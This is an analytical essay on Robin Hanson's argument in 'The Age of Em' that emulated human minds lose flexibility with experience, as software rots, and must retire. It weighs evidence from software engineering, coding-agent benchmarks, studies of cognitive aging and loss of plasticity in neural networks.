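# Mental Aging and Software Rot in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

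## What Hanson claims about aging in emulated minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that a human mind running on a computer would still age. Its hardware could last indefinitely, but the mind would become less flexible as it gained experience. After at most a few centuries of experienced time, it could no longer compete with younger minds for jobs. This claim is part of the book's forecast of an economy in which such minds do most of the work.

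Hanson calls emulated minds ems, short for brain emulations. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Making one requires a scan fine enough to record the brain's cells and their connections, a model of how each type of cell responds to signals, and a computer big enough to run all those models together. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the em reacts to any situation as the scanned person would have. It has that person's memories and habits, and it can hold a job.

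In a conversation with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared this to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the program for the new machine, which requires understanding it in some detail. The other option is to write an emulator, software that makes the new machine look like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. This works even if nobody remembers how the program works. Ems use the second approach, so their makers could end up with minds they can run but do not understand well enough to improve.

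Once a mind exists as data, it is easy to copy. Loading an em into blank hardware produces a second em with the same memories, and the two diverge from then on. Hanson expects that ems can afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time.

An em's speed can also be adjusted. A brain computes in many cells at once, so adding processors makes an em run faster. Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Memory is an exception, because an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same storage, as the research group AI Impacts noted in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. Hanson guesses that the typical em will run at 1,000 times human speed, and he calls such an em a kilo-em.

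Subjective time is the time an em experiences, which equals calendar time multiplied by the em's speed. A kilo-em lives through about 2.7 years in a day and a century in about 36 days. A milli-em, at a thousandth of human speed, needs a thousand calendar years to gain one year of experience. All the ages in Hanson's argument are subjective because, in his account, the mind wears down with experience, however much calendar time that experience takes.

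### The argument in steps

The book's eleventh chapter, "Farewells", opens with sections called "Fragility" and "Retirement". In his summary of the chapter, Hanson writes that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, "become inflexible with experience adapting to particular environments". Within a few subjective centuries, ems therefore can no longer compete with younger ems and must retire, which means leaving work and running at a much slower, cheaper speed.

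This claim is part of a broader hypothesis, which Hanson set out in the blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*: systems that adapt to a context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt again to a new one. He sees this tendency in human and animal brains, in software (where programmers call it rot), in product design, in species and in single cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015), who rejects the idea, restated it as "Hanson's law of computing", under which any software system, advanced intelligences included, is bound to decline. That is stronger than Hanson's claim that systems "tend to" decline. The difference matters for ems because an em economy selects the most productive few hundred or thousand people and copies them in enormous numbers. If some minds were exceptions to the tendency, employers would seek them out.

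Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Systems that adapt to particular circumstances lose flexibility as they do so.
2. The human brain is a system of this kind.
3. An em reproduces the brain's way of learning, and the loss of flexibility along with it.
4. Nobody in the early em era can usefully redesign an em.
5. Competition removes ems that have become less flexible than their rivals.

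Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Evidence about existing software and existing brains can support them or count against them.

Premise 3 looks true by definition, since an em that did not learn as its original did would be a poor emulation, but it also has some empirical content. A model that got the slow changes in the brain slightly wrong could match a person's behavior for a week and drift away from it over a century, in either direction. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, an essay comparing brains with written software, Hanson wrote that what people learn over a lifetime seems to rot slowly, while the older, evolved systems they use to learn show little evidence of rot. An em gets both from its original, so a scan of a fifty-year-old starts work with fifty years of accumulated learning.

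This line also helps explain an apparent contradiction. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson said that em minds would become too fragile to compete after about a subjective century, but later in the episode he praised human minds for integrating a wide range of things without rotting. He was comparing minds with ordinary software, which people throw away and rewrite far sooner. The most charitable reading is that minds rot more slowly than software and that their inherited machinery hardly rots at all.

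Premises 4 and 5 are assumptions of the scenario. Hanson told Fitch that he assumes ems are hard to modify and markets are competitive and lightly regulated because a theorist has to simplify to get concrete results. He compared this to looking for one's keys under the lamppost.

The assumption about redesign is important because an em that engineers could tidy up from time to time might never need to retire. The book allows for perhaps a thousand useful tweaks but no reorganization, because it assumes brains will remain poorly understood. Rafal Smigrodzki disputed this on the Extropy mailing list in June 2016, arguing that the brain is modular and organizes itself from a fairly small number of principles. He pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which use a few hundred electrodes to move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Engineers with access to the state of every simulated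 cell, he argued, could surely do better, keeping an em's most important memories and attitudes and removing the rest.

Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied that one result about limbs does not show that the brain is any more modular than most software. He compared the brain to tangled, decades-old financial programs that survive only as object code, the machine-readable form, without the text that programmers wrote. He said an engineer with dozens of these programs would still struggle to extract a clean, generic financial system from them. People try to rejuvenate legacy software by refactoring, which means reorganizing a program without changing what it does, but they have limited success.

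Hanson has the stronger argument on the evidence that Smigrodzki offered. Moving a limb is a peripheral task for the brain, so it is weak evidence about whether a lawyer's memories can be separated from the lawyer's habits of thought. But premise 4 requires redesign to come later than the first few generations of retirements, and the speed of ems makes that delay less likely, even if redesign is hard. Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two by the calendar, which is one or two thousand subjective years for a kilo-em. Researchers running at that speed would have many working lifetimes to study minds they can copy, pause and inspect cell by cell, and every clan of ems (the copies of one original human) would profit from learning how to redesign them. Jim Rutt made a similar point on The Jim Rutt Show when he suggested setting ten million ems to work on improving ems. Hanson said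 on the same show that people would eventually reorganize and redesign ems, and he counted this among the advantages of ems.

Premise 5 explains why a modest decline would be enough to end a career. In Hanson's scenario, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, so employers have little room to keep a worker who is falling behind. The worker's rival may well be a younger copy of the same person. Old ems "must retire" for economic reasons. An inflexible em might still do its old job perfectly well, and it loses out only when the work changes in a way that a younger em handles better. A government could keep old ems employed by subsidizing them or by restricting the copying of young ones. Hanson assumes that neither happens on a large scale, since limiting copies would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance.

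### What it is that ages

At least three things about an em could in principle deteriorate, and only one of them concerns Hanson here.

The first is hardware. Chips fail, but Hanson expects em hardware to be digital and fault-tolerant, and an em can be moved to a new machine like any other file.

Living neurons accumulate damage, but whether simulated ones do depends on what the modelers include. When Rutt asked how much cellular detail an emulation would need, Hanson answered that the brain is a signal-processing system, and that such systems usually keep the parts that carry signals somewhat separate from the supporting infrastructure. If that is right, modelers could leave out most of the machinery of bodily aging. Rutt was less sure that evolution separates the two so neatly. If he is right, some slow chemical changes may be part of learning, in which case modelers could not simply leave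 them out.

Hanson's claim is about how everything an em has learned is organized, with habits that rest on other habits, concepts that shaped later concepts, and skills tuned to one kind of work. This organization can cause trouble even if no part breaks. A flawless copy on new hardware, with simulated cells that never age, keeps the whole structure, including whatever makes it hard to change. Psychologists describe a related shift in living people, from fluid intelligence (solving new kinds of problems) toward crystallized intelligence (using what one already knows), though in people the shift also reflects aging tissue.

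On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan went through randomly chosen pages of the book and said he was puzzled by Hanson's claim that ems never get physically sick, given the book's discussion of software rot. The two are compatible if physical sickness requires a body that can go wrong, since rot in Hanson's sense requires only a long history of adapting.

An em can reach the end of its working life even though its file can last forever. An archived em does not change in storage, so whenever it is restarted, it is exactly as flexible as it was on the day it was copied. But it lacks everything its continuing self has learned since, and that experience may be what made the continuing self worth hiring. A clan can therefore always supply young members, but no single member can have both two hundred years of experience and the flexibility it had at thirty. Ems can also keep living after they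 retire. Hanson regards slow retirement as very cheap, and thinks a retiree's expected lifespan depends mostly on how long em civilization stays stable.

### When retirement comes

Hanson has given different figures for how long an em remains useful. The summary of the book's chapter puts the limit within a "subjective few centuries". In July 2016, weeks after the book's publication, he told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that ems have a useful career of "perhaps a subjective century". He again said roughly a century on The Jim Rutt Show.

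The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A hundred-year career that starts at 25 ends at 125, and the book's figure is an outer limit. Even so, the range greatly affects how many careers fit into the em era. If that era lasts one or two calendar years, a kilo-em economy has room for ten to twenty successive careers of 100 years, but only three to seven of 300 years.

None of these numbers rests on a measured rate of decline. On the podcast, Hanson derived the century from economic growth. If output doubles about once a month, a kilo-em experiences about a thousand months, or 83 years, per doubling. How long a mind stays flexible is a separate guess that happens to be close to the same figure. Nobody has observed a human mind with 150 years of experience, and the few people who lived past 110 had very old brains by then. Hanson is open about this kind of uncertainty.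 Fitch noted that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, and Hanson answered a worry about its many details by saying that most of the book still holds if a reader changes any one of them.

### Whether ems come first

The book depends on a further premise, that ems will be the first cheap form of human-level AI, and by December 2026 the evidence is heavily against it. Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. He explained on The Jim Rutt Show that he based this estimate on asking AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. Their median answer was five to ten percent of the way to human level, from which he projected two to four centuries for the whole distance. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting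 group, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working emulation. Rutt argued that there would be little point in making ems if other AI reached human level first. Hanson answered that ems need to be the best choice only for some substantial share of jobs. The thesis about aging requires ems to exist and compete for work, but not to arrive first. The order could still matter, because if a more capable AI came before ems, it might be able to reorganize them, and premise 4 would then be much harder to defend.

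## Why software becomes harder to change, and whether it must

The case for mental aging in ems starts from the premise that systems lose flexibility as they adapt. Hanson says software is the example he understands best, and he worked as a software engineer for nine years. He explains how he thinks rot happens in *Rot*, an episode of *Minds Almost Meeting*, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard.

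### How one change makes the next one harder

Engineers divide a large program into modules, parts that they can change with little change to the rest. Carmakers do the same, which is why they can redesign a windshield without touching the brakes. Meeting a new demand, such as different hardware or a feature that customers want, usually takes matching changes in several modules at once. Anyone who later alters one of these modules must alter the others too. The program is now less modular, so the next change takes more work. Hanson also gives an example from office rules, where nobody can revise the rule on pay alone if it has to match the rule on travel expenses. Eventually the owners discard the program and start again, even though the old file is undamaged.

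Callard asked why programmers don't make the change without relying on the match. Hanson called this a deep question and said he had no good answer, but that people who write a lot of software see it happen.

The computer scientist David Parnas had already given much of the answer in his 1994 conference talk *Software Aging*. Programmers divide software into modules by guessing what is likely to change and confining each of those things to a small amount of code. They cannot make everything equally easy to change, so a demand that nobody foresaw will often require changes to several modules. Parnas concluded that aging is inevitable, however careful the work, because designing for change depends on predicting the future. A second reason is that fitting parts closely together has immediate benefits but makes later changes harder. In Callard's own example, her Apple laptop from the early 2000s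 had a battery she could take out with a nickel, while later models were smaller but had the battery built in.

Parnas also distinguished two kinds of aging that people easily confuse. The first, "lack of movement", happens when a program stays the same while users' expectations change. A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly on the right Bendix computer, but nobody would want to use it. The second, "ignorant surgery", happens when people who do not understand a program's design keep changing it. Later maintainers have to know both the original rules and all the exceptions, and after enough changes nobody understands the program.

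Hanson's rot resembles the second kind. An old application that fails on a new version of Windows has a different problem, since nobody has changed it. Hanson goes further than Parnas in not blaming rot on ignorance. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, a written summary of a podcast discussion with Hanson in August 2025, distinguishes rot from technical debt, the extra work that cutting corners creates later. Programmers can clear the debt, but rot builds up even when they work cleanly.

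Hanson describes the same process for a whole system by distinguishing architecture from content. In *Why Does Software Rot?* he defines content as the part that people can easily add to or change without changing the rest, and architecture as everything else, though there is no sharp line between them. In a word processor, for example, fonts are content, and the way the program represents text in memory is architecture. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change, because the content relies on it. Hanson cites related academic work on entrenched design features, which are early choices that become hard to change once later choices depend on them, but he takes no measurements from that work.

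### A worked example with ten modules

In this illustration, whose numbers are not Hanson's, a program starts with 10 modules and no links between them. Each adaptation links two previously unlinked modules, and changing a module also means changing every module directly linked to it. Every link has two ends, so after L adaptations the average module is linked to 2L/10 others, and the average change touches 1 + 2L/10 modules. That is 1 module at first, 3 after 10 adaptations and 5 after 20.

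Suppose a clean rewrite takes as much work as 30 module-changes. After 20 adaptations, the next one takes 5 module-changes in the old program and 1 in a rewritten one. Both versions would then gain links at the same rate, so each later adaptation takes 4 fewer module-changes in the rewritten program. After eight of them, the rewrite has saved more work than it took. Rewriting after every 17 adaptations minimizes the average work per adaptation, at about 4.4 module-changes including the rewrites.

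Refactoring could make rewrites unnecessary. If programmers removed each new link as soon as it appeared, the program would never age, and each adaptation would take 1 module-change plus the work of removing a link. This is less work than periodic rewriting as long as removing a link takes less than about 3.4 module-changes. So even in a model where every adaptation does damage, the program does not have to decline, and whether it does depends on how much work repair takes.

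Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that "we just don't know how to prevent rot at any remotely reasonable cost". Some designers report stopping it completely, but he says these cases mostly involve small and simple systems, stable environments or enormous redesign effort. He told Callard that programmers can refactor a system again, but that doing so works less well. Parnas was more hopeful about routine upkeep. He said programmers can often restore modules at little cost while making changes they have to make anyway, although cleaning up a long-neglected family of products might take several years.

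### Lemire's counterexamples and Hanson's reply

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, Daniel Lemire says he thinks that updating software usually improves it. He points to the programs that run the internet. The Apache web server's name is a pun on "a patched server". Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for PCs with Intel's 386 chip, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. By 2015 it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers. Lemire also uses a Java interface that dates from 1998 or earlier and that he says has become more flexible with each revision. If software really became harder to change with age, every start-up would have to rewrite its web server and database before using them. In practice, start-ups use existing ones, which is much of the reason that new software is cheap to build.

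Lemire says this is because programmers have learned to manage complexity. Modularity lets them trace a phone's sound problem to a driver of a few thousand lines and ignore the millions of other lines. Abstraction lets them write code that plays a song without thinking about the sound chip. They can use test suites to detect when a change has broken something, and version control to undo it. Lemire accepts that complex programs are harder to modify and that technical debt is real, but he thinks debt is as likely to affect young software as old. He attributes much of the rewriting to taste, since writing code is more fun than reading it.

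Lemire also argued that if Hanson is right, we should be able to measure a program's "software age", the damage that its programmers have done to it. There should be some limit on how many modifications a program can take, and heavily developed software such as Linux should age faster than software that people rarely touch. Lemire believes the opposite.

Lemire's examples show that not every heavily modified program soon becomes useless. They are weaker evidence about typical programs because Linux and Apache are survivors. Lemire himself says that the best projects attract the most updates. If so, heavily updated programs may have been flexible from the start and attracted updates because programmers prefer to work on flexible programs.

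Hanson replied in 2016 that systems like these grow old and large because their core architecture does not change. When an architecture suits a stable problem, people keep building on it, since starting a rival from scratch is too much trouble. When a new environment needs a different architecture, they mostly have to start over. He thinks this is why some companies are replacing Oracle's database, which was not designed to run on thousands of servers in a cloud. He says the self-indulgence of young programmers cannot explain how often people start over. He told Callard that Google rewrites almost all its software every three years. His clearest example to her of a stable problem was matrix arithmetic, where code still works decades later because mathematicians do not change the definition of a matrix.

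This is a plausible account of Linux. An operating-system kernel still shares a processor, memory and devices among programs, as it did in 1991. Most new devices need only a new driver, which counts as content.

Hanson defines content as whatever is easy to change. If Linux takes a change easily, the change counts as content, and if it does not, the change counts as architecture. Under that definition, the reply protects the hypothesis from any counterexample. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to classify changes before anybody tried them, and then see whether the same kind of change takes more work in later versions.

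A reader on Overcoming Bias noticed a related problem. An architecture rots when it loses flexibility because people adapt it to support particular content, but it may instead have been too inflexible for the new task from the start. Oracle looks like the second case, since moving it to the cloud might have been just as hard in its first year. I find no answer to this in Hanson's reply, which explains why owners replace software but doesn't show that adapting it made it less flexible.

 

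Hanson made his most testable claim in August 2025, talking with the host Damien Filiatrault in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025). According to Scalable Path, he argued that very few systems survive 40 to 50 years without a full reboot. Linux could test this when it turns 40 in 2031, but it is not obvious what would count as a reboot. Filiatrault raised the "strangler" pattern, in which programmers replace an old system module by module until none of it remains. Hanson agreed that this works but said it only delays the end. If programmers can keep doing it indefinitely, though, the system outlasts all its parts, and it is hard to see what has been lost.

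### Measurements of aging code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has the best available numbers. It tracked the structure of 473 Python projects through their histories, using 13,667 sampled commits (saved changes). It scored each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its length in lines. It defined "erosion" as the share of a program's total score that comes from functions with more than 10 paths, so erosion is high when a few tangled functions contain most of the program's complexity.

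Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, which is only a slight tendency. The most popular projects, which include major frameworks, averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.33 for hobby projects. The gap would probably be wider if years of adaptation did severe damage. But projects that became unworkable are less likely to be popular, and erosion is only a proxy for what Hanson describes, since it does not count links between modules or measure how much work a change takes.

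The same researchers gave AI coding agents 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. The agents had to keep extending their own code without knowing what later steps would require. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files and ends with support for Go, Rust and Java, so an agent that builds Python into the core of its design makes the later steps harder. Erosion rose in 77% of these runs, and about five times as fast per step as in the human projects. The average cost of a step grew 2.2 times from start to finish. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps.

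These agents worked under conditions close to what Parnas called "ignorant surgery". At each step they saw the existing code and the new requirements, but not the earlier conversation in which they had made their design choices. Some of the rise in cost may also be unrelated to rot, since a longer program takes more reading whatever its structure.

Orlanski and colleagues found that telling the agents to avoid common bad habits gave them cleaner code at the start but, across the models, hardly slowed its decline. In the ten-module example, this would be like starting with fewer links and still adding one per adaptation. With this instruction, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The agents had no separate time to refactor, so the experiment mostly shows what happens without upkeep. The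 models tested are also no longer the strongest.

Evidence on upkeep is mixed. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,907 commits in which AI agents set out to refactor open-source Java projects. The agents made classes (units of Java code) slightly smaller and simpler but did not consistently reduce the number of design flaws. Human programmers have had uneven results too. The paper cites one study in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed signs of poor structure and over 30% introduced new ones, but also a dedicated effort at Microsoft that significantly reduced both the dependencies between Windows 7 modules and the defects found after release. The Windows case is more relevant to Hanson because he says such dependencies accumulate. It shows that a well-funded team can remove them, though not that it can do so cheaply.

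An experiment from October gives some idea of how the computation needed for refactoring varies. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had a small open model refactor 24,620 short programs twice, once unaided and once with a tool that listed flaws and scored the code from 1 to 10. They counted a refactoring as effective if it raised the score and the program still passed its tests. The tool increased the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points, but the model used three to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

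For the most degraded programs, those scoring below 4.9 in C++ and 7.1 in Python, the tool led the agent to attempt deeper restructuring, which broke the program more often. This fits Hanson's view that refactoring becomes less effective as a system decays. But Hagatulah and colleagues deliberately kept the tests from the agent, and tests are one of the main defences on Lemire's list. A stronger agent that could run them might do much better on the worst files.

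Cheap AI labor would not settle whether software must become harder to change, because it makes rewriting cheaper as well as repair. If a rewrite in the ten-module example took the work of 10 module-changes instead of 30, the owner would do best to rewrite after every 10 adaptations, and removing links would be worthwhile only if it took less than 1.9 module-changes. AI could therefore make software more disposable even as it makes upkeep cheaper. The strongest evidence against Hanson would be a large program that agents kept adapting to unforeseen demands for years, with the work per change holding steady. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

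### Firms, products, cells and species

Hanson also bases the premise on systems other than software. He named product designs, species and cells in a 2012 post, and has since added firms, empires and legal systems. The evidence for all of these is thinner than for software.

Hanson told Callard that firms grow more slowly as they get older. They accumulate their own procedures, and each department comes to depend on how the others work. In 2025 he added that half the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were not in it 20 years earlier. That shows turnover but not necessarily aging, because, as Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias, a system can die without decaying if its chance of death stays constant over time. To show that firms rot, he would need evidence that older firms are more likely to fail than younger ones of similar size, or that they adapt less well.

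For products, he equates rot with the "innovator's dilemma", the difficulty successful companies have in moving from an established design to a new kind of product. It is hard to separate the effect of the design from that of the company's incentives, since a firm with satisfied customers has good reason to leave a product alone.

Cells are a partial counterexample. A skin cell does not normally become another type of cell, but in 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka returned mouse skin cells to a state much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. This reversed the cells' inflexibility, but they also lost their specialization.

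One reader on Overcoming Bias suspected that Hanson was using "rot" for two different things, since an aging body fails to stay the same and a failing firm doesn't change enough. The reply was that there is a third kind, in which a system becomes fragile through repeated attempts to adapt. Only this third kind supports the thesis about ems, so worn joints and failing hearts are not evidence for it, and neither are firms that failed because they never tried to change.

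Hanson finds an exception among species, where some generalists seem to have stayed adaptable over eons and through many adaptations. Specialists tend to lose that flexibility. He told Callard about a beetle that can live in many habitats. Some of its descendants settle in a desert and become very good at desert life, but if they end up in a jungle, they find it harder to adapt than the original beetle would have. Specialists of this kind leave fewer descendant species.

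Hanson argues that without the exception, life would look very different. If every species lost adaptability at a similar rate, life would have become steadily worse at coping with change and eventually died out. Perhaps a few species could have stayed unchanged in very stable places, and all later life could have descended from them. But then lineages would die out faster the longer they had been away from these refuges, and biologists see no such pattern.

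Hanson thinks the more likely explanation is that preventing rot always takes a lot of resources, and that some lineages have kept devoting those resources to it. Lineages that did not may have won for a while, but they eventually died out. He also considers that evolution may have found design principles that prevent rot and that humans have yet to discover, but then it is odd that individual organisms still age.

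Another reader on Overcoming Bias doubted that anyone could test this. Specialists might be just as able to evolve but have further to go to reach the next workable form, and a lineage with many branches has more chances to get lucky. Hanson's explanation does have the advantage that we can observe part of the sacrifice it implies. Another commenter noted that fish produce thousands of offspring for each one that replaces a parent. Selection among these variants can keep a species adaptable, but it doesn't make an individual fish more adaptable. A clan of ems could use the same method without making any single em more flexible.

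## Whether experience alone makes a mind less flexible

Hanson applies his account of software to people's shift from fluid to crystallized intelligence, a distinction the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in the 1940s. Psychologists test fluid intelligence with unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes, and often test crystallized intelligence with vocabulary questions. On Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson argued that this shift need not have a physical cause. Software becomes inflexible even when its hardware has not decayed, and he thinks the same is probably true of the brain, because learning "makes more and more interconnections".

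Whether he is right matters a great deal for ems. If aging cells cause the decline, an em whose simulated cells do not age would keep the fluid intelligence it had at the time of the scan. If learning causes it, the em will still decline as it gains experience.

Both causes may well contribute, in which case the size of each matters. Readers who discussed *Why Does Software Rot?* used a figure of about five IQ points of fluid intelligence lost per decade. Nobody has measured how much of that loss learning causes. If, for illustration, learning caused half of it and the rate stayed constant, an em would lose 25 points in a subjective century, and a younger copy could easily take its job. If learning caused only a tenth, the em would lose 5 points in a century and 15 in three, and it might stay employed throughout.

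### What studies of aging people measure

Mental abilities peak at very different ages. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* compared 11 age groups, from 20–24 to 85–90, on the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Processing speed fell steadily from the youngest group onward. Verbal comprehension, which is close to crystallized intelligence, peaked at 45–54, stayed fairly level until the early seventies and dropped sharply at about 80.

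Studies of narrower abilities agree less. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak of executive function (planning and controlling one's attention) at 22, memory for events at 28 and working memory at 34, with a steep fall after about 75. In *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations*, a Finnish study of people aged 7 to 92, learning and memory peaked before 20, while working memory held steady or rose during adulthood. In *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled repeated tests of 14,389 adults from three cohorts, memory clearly declined only after 50, while attention, language and executive function began to drop in the early thirties.

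Some of this disagreement probably comes from the tests. In all the studies, some abilities start to decline by the early thirties, when dementia is very rare. That fits Hanson's view, but it also fits biological aging, since a 35-year-old has both older cells and more experience than a 20-year-old. The pooled study also found that abilities changed very differently from person to person, which matters for ems because employers would copy people who decline slowly.

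Some apparent decline may be a side effect of knowing more. Michael Ramscar and colleagues (2014), in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline*, trained simple learning models on different amounts of text to represent younger and older readers. The models trained on more text responded more slowly in simulated word-recognition tests because they had more words to tell apart, although nothing in them had deteriorated. The same approach suggests that older people find it harder to memorize pairs of unrelated words because long experience has taught them that those words do not go together.

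This is some of the best support for Hanson from research on people, because it shows how experience could slow a mind and hinder some new learning without any cell damage. But this kind of aging is fairly mild. If an em were slower only because it had a larger vocabulary to search, its employer could rent slightly faster hardware. Trouble learning word pairs that contradict long experience is closer to what Hanson means, but learning word pairs is very different from changing professions.

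Mischa von Krause, Stefan Radev and Andreas Voss (2022) analyzed response times from about 1.2 million people who had taken an online sorting test. Their model separately estimates how fast people weigh evidence, how much evidence they want before answering, and how long they take to see the item and press a key. Responses slowed from the twenties onward, mostly because people became more cautious and took longer to see the item and press the key. They weighed evidence at nearly the same speed until about 60.

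If that holds, four decades of adult experience do little to slow simple decisions. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* is less clear. It reports no link between age and the speed of weighing evidence in most tasks, but in an exploratory analysis that speed rose until about age 30 and then fell steadily until about 60. Neither result is much evidence about flexibility, since a person can sort items quickly and still be unable to learn a new trade.

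### Biological damage and weaker incentives

Lemire thinks physical damage explains much of the decline. Aging brains lose neurons and become inflamed, hormone levels fall, and a person who reaches 90 has about a one-in-three chance of dementia. A reader of Hanson's 2016 post pointed out that muscle and liver cells also deteriorate with age, though their tasks never change, and asked why the brain's decline at the same time should have an entirely different cause. Hanson answered that it is far from obvious that cell aging causes all human degradation. That reply is fair, because his thesis needs only part of the decline to come from learning, but it gives no reason to think that part is large.

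There is direct evidence for the physical part. *Increased variability in reaction time is associated with amyloid beta pathology* studied people who were born in the same week and tested at about 70. Those with signs of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, had more variable reaction times. Differences in length of experience cannot explain this result, because the participants were almost the same age. *Two separate, large cohorts reveal potential modifiers of age-associated variation*, which used online tests of 75,666 people aged 18 to 85, identified stroke and education as factors that may alter how reaction time changes with age.

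Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of experience from those of brain aging, because everyone with fifty years of experience also has a brain at least fifty years old. Comparing people of different ages at the same time adds another problem, because they were born into different conditions. In *Secular Improvements in Cognitive Aging*, people over 65 averaged 33.9 on a test of cognitive speed in 2002, while people of nearly the same average age averaged 37.2 in 2014. Middle-aged people improved by a similar amount. In a single survey, some of that difference between generations would look like an effect of aging.

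*Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* found that performance peaked at 17 among people whose education ended with high school and at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree, about when each group graduates. Peak ages may therefore also partly reflect when people stop studying.

Even if researchers could perfectly separate the effects of learning from those of biological aging, their data would cover less than a century of adult life. An effect of learning too small to detect over fifty years could still end an em's career after three hundred, while a larger effect could level off once a mind had settled into its habits. Human data cannot distinguish these cases, and disease distorts the measurements most in the last decades of life.

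Experienced people may also learn less because they have less reason to. Lemire points out that a person who can already make a living gains little from a new skill, so new fields fill up with young people. Readers of *Why Does Software Rot?* argued over the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die. One reader estimated that a top scientist has a lead of only 10 or 15 IQ points over ordinary researchers and has lost much of it by age 50 or 60. But the scientist has gained knowledge of the old theory, which is a good reason to go on defending it. Another reader doubted that fluid intelligence had much to do with resistance to new theories, since Einstein's arguments against quantum mechanics nearly stumped Niels Bohr.

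Experienced ems should have more incentive to retrain than older humans do. A person of 60 has few working years left to profit from retraining, but an em might have a subjective century, so it would have good reason to learn a new line of work if its old one disappeared. An em that declined to retrain only because retraining did not pay would not be inflexible in Hanson's sense.

### Artificial networks that stop learning

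Another objection came from a reader who thought artificial neural networks would not rot. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, to reduce errors. A network usually still works after a small change, whereas a written program often breaks, so training can move a network step by step from an old task to a new one. Tasks also have things in common, so old learning should help with new learning. The reader argued that if a network did worse than one that started afresh, that would only show that the learning method was bad.

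Hanson replied that networks had not yet dealt with the kind of complex systems in which rot appears. Networks have less architecture than written software, but they still have some, and he expected those that designed their own architectures to rot too. Both sides were mostly guessing then, but researchers have since studied the question as "loss of plasticity", a declining ability to learn new things, which is distinct from forgetting old ones. The evidence is useful here because a network's weights are stored numbers, with no cells to age.

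Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network to distinguish two categories of photograph at a time, for example cats and houses. They used 1,000 categories, with 700 images each, from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 images 250 times and then had to classify the other 200. It then moved on to a different pair, keeping all its weights except those leading into its two output units, which the researchers reset. Later pairs were no harder on average, so falling scores meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

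On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, or worse. This happened at every learning rate the researchers reported, with results averaged over 30 runs. Across their experiments, they found that many units had become dormant, hardly responding to any input, and that others had become too similar to each other.

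Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of each unit's contribution, multiplying the strength of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it resets the unit with the lowest score, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that it has no effect on the network's output at first. The program doesn't reset that unit again until it has had time to learn. In one experiment, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

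That was enough. In a second test, a network learned 100 categories of images, five at a time. Its earlier learning helped until it reached about 40 categories, then began to hurt. It finished 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this loss. Simply penalizing large weights also preserved plasticity in many of the experiments.

Old learning does help with new learning at first, as the reader expected in the 2016 exchange, but under standard training the benefit runs out, as Hanson expected. A small change to the learning method removed the problem, which favors the reader's side. This change, continual backpropagation, refreshes idle units without requiring any knowledge of what the network has learned, whereas refactoring requires somebody to understand the program. It therefore looks more like one of the small tweaks that Hanson's scenario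 allows than like a reorganization. It is unknown whether it would work in an emulated brain without damaging the person.

These networks also do not seem to age the way Hanson describes. He thinks the things a mind learns come to depend too much on each other. The networks' dormant and duplicate units suggest that they are instead running short of usable units.

### Larger models and gentler changes

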